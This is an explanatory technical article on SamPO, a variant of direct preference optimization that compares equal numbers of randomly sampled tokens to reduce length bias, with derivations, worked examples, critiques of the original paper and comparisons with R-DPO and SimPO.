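# SamPO: removing the length bias of direct preference optimization by down-sampling tokens

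## Why response length enters the DPO loss

SamPO is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on human preferences. It compares two responses using equal numbers of randomly drawn tokens instead of all their tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues presented it in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2024.

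### From preference pairs to a sum over tokens

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$. In each pair, a human annotator or a strong language model has marked one response as better. This is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such pairs to train a separate reward model that gives every response a single score. They then train the language model to earn high scores while keeping it close to the original model.

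*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) did away with the separate reward model. DPO works with two copies of one language model: the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose weights change during training, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy against which the policy is compared. The method rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model, the best policy is

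$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which an annotator prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel, and the loss is

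$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right].$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. The reward margin $\Delta$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and training lowers the loss by increasing this margin.

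Length comes in with the next line of algebra. A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\Delta = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \rho_{w,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \rho_{l,t}\right), \qquad \rho_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x, y_{<t}).$$

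$T_w$ and $T_l$ are the token counts of the chosen and the rejected response. Each summand $\rho$, called a token ratio, is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for one token to the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if less likely. A 400-token response contributes 400 terms and a 40-token response contributes 40, and the formula does not divide by $T_w$ or $T_l$ to correct for the difference.

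Lu and colleagues loosely call each sum a KL divergence. A KL divergence is an average of log ratios over everything a model might produce, weighted by that model's probabilities, and it is never negative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain in *From r to Q* that if the reference model generates the tokens, the expected log ratio equals minus the KL divergence between reference model and policy. The log ratio of a token in one fixed response from a dataset is a single term of such an average and can be positive or negative, which matters for the argument about length.

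The sum may not be a defect. In the same work, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again at the token level. They start from a preference model that compares the total reward of one response over its $N$ tokens with the total reward of the other over its $M$ tokens, and they arrive at the same two sums. In that model, a long response that keeps earning reward should have a higher total. An objection to DPO based on length therefore needs evidence that, in practice, the extra terms follow the token count more closely than they follow quality.

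### Two causes of verbosity

Preference-trained models tend to write longer answers without a matching gain in quality. One cause is length bias in the data. Annotators and judges tend to prefer the longer of two responses, and a model trained with any loss function will learn this preference from the labels. Length reliance, by contrast, is a property of the DPO loss itself, whose margin and gradient depend on the number of tokens in each response. It would remain even if annotators were indifferent to length. Earlier work mostly attributed the longer answers to the labels, but the case for SamPO depends on length reliance being a separate problem.

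Preference labels often favor longer responses only slightly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in two standard datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5 percent. In TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of about 8 percent. Yet models trained with DPO on these data wrote answers about twice as long as the ones in the datasets.

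Something amplifies the bias, but the doubling alone does not show that the sum over tokens is responsible. Park and colleagues point out that RLHF models also lengthen their answers far more than the label statistics suggest, even though their reward is one number per response. They link the effect in DPO to the policy drifting into lengths that the training data do not cover, and found longer answers at smaller values of $\beta$, where the policy is freer to move. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a later survey (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), likewise traces length hacking to a biased reward combined with weak regularization. Lu and colleagues regard length reliance as a drawback specific to DPO. If they are right, it adds to a mechanism that DPO and RLHF share, and an experiment has to separate the two.

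Improvement is also hard to measure, because the usual judges favor long answers too. In AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates GPT-4 gave 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16% by adding a prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical responses. A training method that only lengthened answers could therefore look like an improvement on such a test.

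The length-controlled win rate is the standard correction. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with length as one predictor, and then computes the win rate with the length term removed. The correction is useful but rough, because removing the effect of length can also remove some credit for useful detail. Hu and colleagues found that pasting the same answer three times pushed the win rate below 50%, and they conclude that judges respond mainly to the additional information that longer answers usually carry. When they matched the baseline answers to the length of the model's answers, DPO still improved the Tulu 2 models, though by less than on the ordinary benchmark.

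### Two example pairs

Two invented pairs make the arithmetic concrete. Both use $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lu and colleagues set for their two larger models.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Implicit rewards | Margin $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 200 tokens, mean token ratio 0.05 | 100 tokens, mean token ratio 0.05 | 1.0 and 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pair B | 100 tokens, mean token ratio 0.08 | 200 tokens, mean token ratio 0.05 | 0.8 and 1.0 | −0.2 |

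In pair A, the policy has moved towards both responses by the same amount per token, so the whole margin of 0.5 comes from the extra 100 tokens. Whenever two responses share a mean token ratio $m$ in this way, the margin is $\beta m (T_w - T_l)$, which is proportional to the difference in length. In pair B, the chosen response has a clearly higher implicit reward per token, but the rejected one has the higher total because it is twice as long. In Lu and colleagues' terms, DPO overestimates the reward in pair A and underestimates it in pair B.

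### What length does to the gradient

From these misjudged margins Lu and colleagues draw a conclusion about training. Pairs with overestimated rewards, they argue, contribute more to the gradient, so that DPO learns from long, plausible chosen responses and neglects short, sound ones. The gradient of the loss does not bear this out:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\right)\right].$$

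The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls as the margin rises. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that examples count for more when the implicit rewards put the two responses in the wrong order. Pair A, with its inflated margin, gets a weight of 0.38, and pair B gets 0.55. R-DPO, the remedy of Park and colleagues, depends on this behaviour, since it adds a length term to the margin to give pairs with a longer chosen response less weight.

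The claim would follow from the gradient formula that Lu and colleagues give, which uses $\Delta$ itself as the weight, but that formula cannot be right. The policy and the reference model are identical when training begins, so every token ratio and every margin is 0. With $\Delta$ as the weight, the gradient would also be zero and the model would never train. A negative margin, as in pair B, would reverse the update and make the chosen response less likely.

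Length does affect the gradient through the number of tokens, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is a sum with one gradient per token. Pair A supplies 200 token gradients that raise probabilities and 100 that lower them, and pair B supplies the reverse. At the start of training every weight is one half, so nothing offsets the difference in counts. Later the weights offset part of it. At the margins in the table, the chosen tokens of pair A have a combined weight of about 76 (200 times 0.38) and those of pair B about 55. These totals are only a rough guide, because gradients are vectors and partly cancel. If they point in unrelated directions, the sum of 200 is closer to 1.4 times the size of the sum of 100 than to twice its size. The long chosen response still has an advantage here, but the advantage comes from its token count, and its "overestimated" reward reduces it.

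Using the word "overestimated" assumes that token ratios on chosen responses are positive, which DPO does not guarantee. If the mean ratio in pair A were −0.05 for both responses, the margin would be −0.5 and the longer chosen response would look worse because of its length. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR. When supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on example answers) came before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the chosen rewards stayed above zero. They explain the decline using the KL identity. Implicit rewards start at zero, and their average over the reference model's own output has to become negative once the policy moves. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of its output,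 so their rewards should fall too.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on a test set after DPO. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) describe it as a known tendency of DPO that both probabilities fall towards zero, and cite eleven earlier papers. They also prove that the DPO loss can be derived from a second optimization problem, which penalizes movement away from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Under a mild assumption, the solutions to this problem give each of those responses at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its probability under the reference model, so its token ratios sum to −1 or lower whether it was chosen or rejected.

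Negative ratios do not remove the pressure towards length and may well increase it. In the version of pair A with a margin of −0.5, a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.38 multiplies the same 200 upward token gradients. So the practical worry about long chosen responses can hold even when their rewards are what Lu and colleagues call underestimated.

### Training on long and on short chosen responses

To test whether DPO relies on response length, Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 preference pairs each from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. They selected the pairs only by response length. The chosen response is always the longer of the two in the "long" subset and always the shorter in the "short" subset. They then trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on each subset and on the full data. Before this training, the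 model averaged 49.69 across five benchmarks, which include tests of grade-school mathematics and general knowledge. They also include IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, and on which the model scored 37.17.

| Training data | DPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, average | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" subset | 50.99 | 37.89 | 50.75 | 38.01 |
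| "short" subset | 40.59 | 6.00 | 49.73 | 33.93 |
| all pairs | 51.97 | 43.76 | 52.81 | 44.12 |

DPO on the "short" subset left the model nine points below where it started. IFEval accounts for most of the drop, but mathematics also fell, from 40.56 to 34.50. Lu and colleagues argue that, because the subsets come from the same distribution, the contrast between the first two rows proves that length alone changes the outcome.

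That inference is premature, because sorting by length also sorts by content. A short response that beats a longer one may have won because the longer one contained an error, strayed from the question or ignored a length limit, whereas a long winner may have offered more detail. The subsets can differ in their prompts, in the kinds of mistake they contain and in how far apart the two responses are in quality. The shorter response is also always the preferred one in the "short" subset, so a model could learn from the labels alone to write too little, which would lower its score on a benchmark that requires 400 words.

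The comparison across a row is better evidence, since the pairs stay the same and only the loss changes. On the "short" subset, SamPO, which sums over as many tokens of the longer response as the shorter one has, scored 9.1 points above DPO. Biased labels cannot explain that gap, because both methods used the same labels. It may instead come from the number of token gradients, since the rejected response is longer in every pair of this subset and DPO therefore applies more downward gradients than upward ones, while SamPO applies equal numbers. However, the model trained with SamPO only matched its starting average, at 49.73, and its IFEval score was still about three points below the starting value.

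In the other two rows, the choice of loss made little difference. DPO scored 0.24 points higher than SamPO on the "long" subset, where length reliance should also have distorted the margins. SamPO's 0.84-point lead on all pairs comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model recognizes true statements. In the paper's main comparison, DPO averages 52.80 with the same model and dataset, almost the same as SamPO's 52.81 here. The experiment therefore supports the claim that length reliance is harmful when the rejected responses are consistently longer, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting SamPO to improve results on ordinary data, where the chosen responses tend to be longer.

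## How SamPO computes the reward from equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the preference pairs, the two models and the form of the DPO loss. It changes only which token ratios enter the reward margin. One training step on one pair runs as follows:

1. The policy and the reference model each process the prompt with the complete chosen response and with the complete rejected response, which gives a token ratio for every position.
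2. The length of the shorter response becomes the sample size, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$.
3. A random draw picks $T_m$ positions from each response, with every position equally likely.
4. SamPO adds up the token ratios at the drawn positions of each response, subtracts the rejected sum from the chosen one and multiplies by $\beta$.
5. The result takes the place of $\Delta$ in the usual loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$.

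If $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the drawn positions in the chosen and the rejected response, the new margin is

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t \in D_w} \rho_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in D_l} \rho_{l,t}\right), \qquad |D_w| = |D_l| = T_m.$$

SamPO doesn't shorten the text, so a token at position 150 still has the 149 tokens before it as context, including those that the draw skipped. The appendix of Lu and colleagues obscures this because it writes the sampled term as a product of token probabilities from 1 to $T_m$. Read literally, that is the probability of only the first $T_m$ tokens. But they define the draw as uniform over all tokens, which rules out this reading. The definition also implies that both models use the same positions, since a token ratio compares the two models' probabilities for the same token.

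The definition does not specify whether a position can be drawn more than once. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, reimplemented SamPO as a baseline for a study on teaching models new facts. Their version draws tokens without replacement and redraws them at every training step. Without replacement, the shorter response contributes all its tokens, and two responses of equal length give exactly the DPO margin. Drawing with replacement would, on average, miss about 37% of the shorter response's tokens at each step and count others more than once. The calculations below assume draws without replacement.

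Skipping token ratios saves no computation, because both models still process every token. Lu and colleagues report that random sampling lengthens training only slightly, but they don't give a separate figure. The sampling selects from numbers that the models have already produced, so it should take little time compared with a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. TRL, the training library that Yamamoto and Kawahara used, has no SamPO option, so they had to add one.

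Lu and colleagues also train a second version, Iterative SamPO, which updates the reference model from the policy during training. If an update copies the policy's weights, the two models are identical again, every token ratio returns to zero, and later changes are measured from the copied weights. The policy can therefore move further from the original model than a fixed reference would allow. The preference pairs stay the same, unlike in iterative schemes that collect new responses from the current policy in each round. The three trained models listed in *SamPO* (Junrulu, 2024), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are all Iterative SamPO.

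### The expected margin and its noise

Lu and colleagues do not work out what the draw does on average, but the textbook formulas for sampling without replacement give the answer. Let a response have $T$ tokens whose ratios have mean $m$ and variance $S^2$. The sum of $T_m$ randomly drawn ratios then has

$$\text{expectation } T_m\, m \qquad \text{and variance } T_m\left(1 - \frac{T_m}{T}\right)S^2.$$

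For the shorter response $T_m = T$, so the variance is zero and all the noise comes from the longer one. The expected margin is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\, T_m\,(m_w - m_l).$$

In pair A of the earlier example, the two responses have equal mean ratios, so SamPO's margin is 0, while DPO's is +0.5. In pair B, the means are 0.08 and 0.05, and SamPO's margin is +0.3, while DPO's is −0.2. The correction also works when training has lowered the probability of both responses. If both responses in pair A have a mean ratio of −0.05, DPO's margin is −0.5 and SamPO's is again 0.

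The margin still depends on length through the factor $T_m$, because SamPO equalizes token counts within each pair but not across pairs. If two pairs have the same difference in means, a pair of 400-token responses gets four times the margin of a pair of 100-token responses.

A single draw is noisier when the token ratios vary more. If the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the longer response of each pair, the sampled sum has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.21. Pair A would then have a margin of 0 ± 0.21, and pair B's margin would have the wrong sign in about 8% of draws. There is no such noise at the very start of training, because all ratios are zero.

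The gradient, by contrast, depends on which tokens are drawn, even at the first training step. Each token of the longer response enters the sum with probability $T_m/T$, and at the start every pair has the same weight of one half. The expected gradient from the longer response is therefore $T_m/T$ times its DPO gradient, while the shorter response keeps its full gradient. In pair A, SamPO sums 100 upward and 100 downward token gradients, whereas DPO sums 200 upward and 100 downward. Later in training, the factor $T_m/T$ is only approximate, because the weight $\sigma(-\Delta_{\text{SamPO}})$ depends on the same draw as the gradients it multiplies.

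When the two responses in a pair differ greatly in length, SamPO uses little of the longer one. If a 400-token response is paired with a 40-token one, SamPO ignores 360 tokens of the longer response at each step. Lu and colleagues trained their two larger models for three epochs, so each pair came up three times. If the tokens are sampled again each time, a given token of the 400-token response has a 73% chance of never being included in the sum. For a pair with a length ratio of two to one, the chance is 12.5%.

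### Averaging instead of sampling

If only the mean token ratios matter in expectation, averaging looks like the simpler solution. The difficulty is scale. Dividing each sum by its length turns the margin of pair B into 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.003, and $\beta$ would need a value hundreds of times larger to have its usual effect. Lu and colleagues therefore multiply the averages by the mean length of the two responses, and call the result DPO-SANorm:

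$$\Delta_{\text{SANorm}} = \beta\,\frac{T_w + T_l}{2}\,(m_w - m_l).$$

The margin has the same sign as SamPO's expected margin but is larger whenever the responses differ in length. The table also gives each response's total token weight, which is its number of tokens times their average weight in the sum.

| | DPO | SamPO (on average) | DPO-SANorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, pair A | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
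| Margin, pair B | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Total token weight in pair A, chosen and rejected | 200 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 150 and 150 |
| Total token weight in pair B, chosen and rejected | 100 and 200 | 100 and 100 | 150 and 150 |

Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because, they argue, averaging removes the variance among tokens. But this variance doesn't seem to add useful information. DPO's sum is the mean ratio times the length, so, like the average, it doesn't depend on how the ratios vary around their mean. In SamPO, the variation only adds random error, which is as likely to favor the worse response as the better one.

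Sampling still scored better in the paper's test. The runs below all start from Tulu2-13B-SFT, whose answers average 262 tokens, and use the full UltraFeedback data.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average of five benchmarks | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.02 | 52.80 | 372 |
| SamPO | 17.60 | 52.99 | 339 |
| DPO-SANorm | 14.53 | 52.40 | 283 |
| SamPO with the largest ratios | 14.34 | 52.25 | 341 |

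DPO-SANorm kept answers much shorter than SamPO did, so SamPO's advantage cannot come from tighter control of length. Noise from the sampling is one possible explanation, but it has little effect on the loss. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, noise in the margin slightly raises the average loss, which penalizes uneven token ratios in the longer response. With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed above, the increase for pair A is about 0.006 on a loss of 0.69. Leaving random tokens out of the gradient might also reduce overfitting, as dropout does by switching off random parts of a network during training. This is speculation, because the experiment does not isolate the effect.

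The other obvious possible explanation is a difference in scale. For a pair with a length ratio of two to one, DPO-SANorm amounts to SamPO without noise and with $\beta$ multiplied by 1.5. To test the effect of $\beta$, Lu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with SamPO for one epoch at each of five values. Before this training, the model's answers averaged 421 tokens.

| $\beta$ | Answer length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
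|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 317 | 33.12 | 24.81 |
| 0.05 | 396 | 29.99 | 27.55 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 29.06 | 27.88 |
| 0.3 | 422 | 28.46 | 28.22 |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.71 | 26.71 |

A larger $\beta$ lowered the length-controlled win rate and kept answers near their original length. On Tulu2, DPO-SANorm likewise scores lower than SamPO and gives answers closer in length to the starting model's. But doubling $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the win rate here by less than one point, so a factor of 1.5 on some pairs probably does not explain a gap of three points, unless Tulu2 is much more sensitive to $\beta$. Multiplying each mean by $T_m$ would test this directly, because it gives SamPO's expected margin without sampling, but Lu and colleagues report no such run.

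Chance could also explain part of the gap. With 805 prompts, a win rate of about 12% has a standard error of roughly one point, and the Tulu2 comparison rests on one run per method. Lu and colleagues did train Iterative SamPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct with three random seeds. The length-controlled win rates were 35.14, 34.41 and 34.01, and the benchmark averages differed by only 0.22 points, so the random draws do not make the method unstable. The main comparison uses the seed with the highest win rate, about 0.6 points above the mean of the three. The three-point gap on Tulu2 is larger than the variation between seeds on Llama3, but it is weak evidence that sampling is better than averaging in general.

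Lu and colleagues describe a larger $\beta$ as more intense training, but in DPO it means a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the answer lengths in the table fit that standard meaning. Park and colleagues found that DPO produced longer answers at small values of $\beta$, whereas in the table SamPO produced shorter ones. This difference would be expected if SamPO removes the pressure towards length, but the two studies used different models and data, and the table includes no DPO runs for comparison. The setting with the best length-controlled score, $\beta = 0.01$, has the lowest ordinary win rate, so the choice of $\beta$ depends on which score one trusts.

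### Random tokens and informative tokens

Random sampling is as likely to keep a comma as a decisive word. Lu and colleagues therefore tried keeping the $T_m$ largest token ratios of each response instead of random ones. This version's length-controlled win rate on Tulu2 was 14.34, slightly below DPO's, and they conclude that random selection is better.

The result does not show whether informative tokens would help, because this selection brings back the reliance on length. It keeps every token of the shorter response but only the tokens with the highest ratios from the longer one. If the ratios in pair A's chosen response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the top half of its 200 ratios averages about 0.29, so its implicit reward is 2.9, against 0.5 for the rejected response. The margin of 2.4 is almost five times as large as DPO's, even though the two responses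 have the same mean ratio. In pair B, the same selection would favor the longer, rejected response.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, describe the length bias in terms of token weights. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so the total weights of two responses differ by their difference in length. SamPO makes the totals equal by giving sampled tokens a weight of 1 and the others 0. LD-DPO gives full weight to the first $T_m$ tokens and less to the rest. Li and colleagues object that such rules correct the totals but do not account for which tokens matter for the instruction. Their own method gives each response the same total as SamPO, $T_m$, but assigns more of it to tokens with a close counterpart in the other response, judged by the model's internal representations. They reason that content common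 to both answers is more likely to be relevant to the question. This assumption can fail when a single differing token, such as a wrong number, is the whole reason for a preference.

The objection is reasonable when the useful content is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose the chosen response in pair A gets its total from 20 tokens with a ratio of 0.5 each, and the other 180 have a ratio of zero. DPO counts all 20 and gives the response an implicit reward of 1.0. SamPO samples about 10 of them on an average step and gives it 0.5, so the neutral text around the good passage halves its reward. A developer who wants concise answers may welcome that, but it is an error under the token-level preference model of Rafailov and colleagues, in which people compare total rewards.

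### The link to the RLHF objective

Sampling also has a theoretical drawback, because DPO's derivation uses the probability of the complete response. That probability appears in both formulas that summarize the method in RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*. On average, SamPO replaces the implicit reward $\hat r(y)$ with $(T_m/T)\,\hat r(y)$. Scaling the full reward this way would multiply the $Z(x)$ terms by $T_m/T_w$ and $T_m/T_l$, so they would cancel only if the two responses had the same length.

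In SamPO, a response's score also depends on the response it is paired with, because $T_m$ does. The Bradley-Terry model requires one fixed reward per response, so the margins between three responses have to add up. Suppose a prompt has three answers: P has 200 tokens and a mean ratio of 0.09, Q has 100 tokens and 0.06, and R has 200 tokens and 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, SamPO's expected margin is 0.3 for P over Q and 0.3 for Q over R. The margin for P over R should therefore be 0.6, but it is 1.2, because SamPO uses 200 tokens from each response in that pair instead of 100. No fixed reward can produce these three margins, so SamPO loses DPO's exact link to maximizing a reward under a KL penalty.

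Averaging loses it as well. DPO-SANorm multiplies the implicit reward by $(T_w + T_l)/(2T)$, which again depends on the other response's length, and SimPO drops the reference model. SamPO at least reduces to DPO when the responses have equal length, and it still measures every sampled token against the reference model. Yamamoto and Kawahara left SimPO out of their experiments because they rely on the reference model to protect knowledge that the policy has already stored.

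Keeping the reference model does not preserve the guarantee that comes with the RLHF objective. Yamamoto and Kawahara derive it in one step. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ must do at least as well on that objective as the reference model, which pays no KL penalty, so

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in expected reward. The bound limits how far the ideal policy can move, but it does not carry over to a loss with a different optimum. It is not a firm guarantee for DPO either, because a policy can overshoot the optimum if training runs too long. And since Pipano and colleagues derived the DPO loss from a second optimization problem with different solutions, using the unmodified loss does not by itself ensure that training reaches the RLHF optimum.

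## SamPO, R-DPO and SimPO compared in the original experiments

R-DPO and SimPO are also designed to reduce verbosity, but they change different parts of the loss. R-DPO keeps DPO's full sums over tokens and its exact link to a reward-maximization objective. SimPO replaces the sums with averages and drops the reference model.

### R-DPO adds a length term to the margin

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. The best policy is then

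$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta},$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Solving for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the usual loss with a new margin:

$$\Delta_{\text{R-DPO}} = \Delta + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l).$$

The new term has a plus sign, so it raises the margin when the chosen response is longer. It still works as a length penalty because $r$ stands for the annotators' reward, and the term accounts for part of their preference. If the longer response won, its length already explains some of the choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair than it would without the term, and it has more to learn if the shorter response won. The table shows this for the two example pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Weighted tokens are the number of tokens times the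 gradient weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which for SamPO is evaluated at its expected margin.

| | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, pair A (chosen response longer) | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Margin, pair B (chosen response shorter) | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gradient weight, pairs A and B | 0.38 and 0.55 | 0.18 and 0.77 | 0.50 and 0.43 |
| Weighted tokens in pair A, chosen and rejected | 76 and 38 | 36 and 18 | 50 and 50 |
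| Weighted tokens in pair B, chosen and rejected | 55 and 110 | 77 and 154 | 43 and 43 |

R-DPO and SamPO shift the margin in opposite directions in both pairs. R-DPO changes how much each pair counts but leaves the two-to-one token imbalance within it. SamPO balances the tokens within each pair, which also changes how much the pair counts as a by-product.

R-DPO also penalizes length rather than only neutralizing it. In its ideal solution, each extra token multiplies a response's probability, relative to the reference model, by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, a reduction of about 10 percent per token with the values above. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so a developer who changes one has to reconsider the other.

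In Park and colleagues' tests, R-DPO shortened answers without significantly changing the win rates judged by GPT-4 at the same $\beta$. DPO can also keep answers short if $\beta$ is high, but R-DPO models with a lower $\beta$ and the same average length scored almost 20 percent higher on dialogue and almost 15 percent higher on summaries.

One measurement counts against the diagnosis behind SamPO. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the training data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on the trained policy's own answers. If summing over tokens systematically inflated the rewards of long responses, the correlation should also have appeared in the training data. The result doesn't rule out an imbalance in the number of token gradients, which can exist even when rewards and lengths are uncorrelated.

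### SimPO averages log-probabilities

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to the reference model itself. A trained model generates text from the policy's probabilities alone, whereas DPO's reward depends on a comparison with another model. The two can disagree. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability in almost half. SimPO therefore uses that average as the reward:

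$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

A method without a reference model has to average log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so the sum falls as the response gets longer. At an average of −1 per token, a 200-token response totals −200 and a 100-token response totals −100, regardless of quality. DPO removes most of this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

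The constant $\gamma$ sets a target gap. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is positive only when the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.56, which means its tokens are typically more than about 1.75 times as probable. SimPO's margin can't be calculated for pairs A and B because they specify only token ratios, and a common word and a rare one can have the same ratio. If the averages in pair A were −0.9 and −1.1, the expression would be 2.5 × 0.2 − 1.4 = −0.9, regardless of the lengths. SimPO thus also removes the dependence on length across pairs that SamPO retains through $T_m$.

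Meng and colleagues tested the averaging on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Summing instead of averaging cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 on the base version and from 32.1 to 19.1 on the instruction-tuned version. They also added averaging to DPO while keeping the reference model. This raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0 on the base model, where the training data strongly favored longer responses, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on the instruction-tuned model, where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths. Besides correcting for length, averaging shrinks the margin, which may explain some of the drop.

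SamPO adds no numerical setting to DPO, though iterative SamPO requires deciding when to update the reference model. R-DPO adds $\alpha$, and SimPO adds $\gamma$ and needs a much larger $\beta$. SimPO needs the least compute because it doesn't run the reference model over the data. Meng and colleagues found that it took about 20 percent less time and 10 percent less memory than an ordinary implementation of DPO.

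### Results on UltraFeedback

For their main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B-SFT and Llama3-8B-Instruct on the full UltraFeedback data. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), IFEval, PiQA (everyday physical knowledge), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA. They used AlpacaEval 2 to measure win rates and answer lengths. In the table, "LC" is the length-controlled win rate. Lu and colleagues label R-DPO "Length-normed DPO" in their own tables, although the method doesn't divide by length.

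| Method | Llama3: accuracy | Llama3: LC | Llama3: tokens | Tulu2: accuracy | Tulu2: LC | Tulu2: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.09 | 22.92 | 421 | 49.69 | 9.99 | 262 |
| DPO | 62.76 | 23.20 | 422 | 52.80 | 15.02 | 372 |
| Iterative DPO | 62.60 | 25.50 | 403 | 52.92 | 14.24 | 400 |
| R-DPO | 61.82 | 27.44 | 377 | 52.57 | 13.40 | 250 |
| SimPO | 64.06 | 31.29 | 375 | 50.52 | 7.84 | 336 |
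| SamPO | 64.07 | 32.01 | 375 | 52.99 | 17.60 | 339 |
| Iterative SamPO | 65.55 | 35.14 | 377 | 53.36 | 17.52 | 347 |

Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.18 for SamPO on Llama3, but SamPO's five scores average 64.07. All these results date from 2024 and are useful for comparing methods, but not for judging what models can do now. By September of that year, Meng and colleagues had already reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4 with SimPO on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

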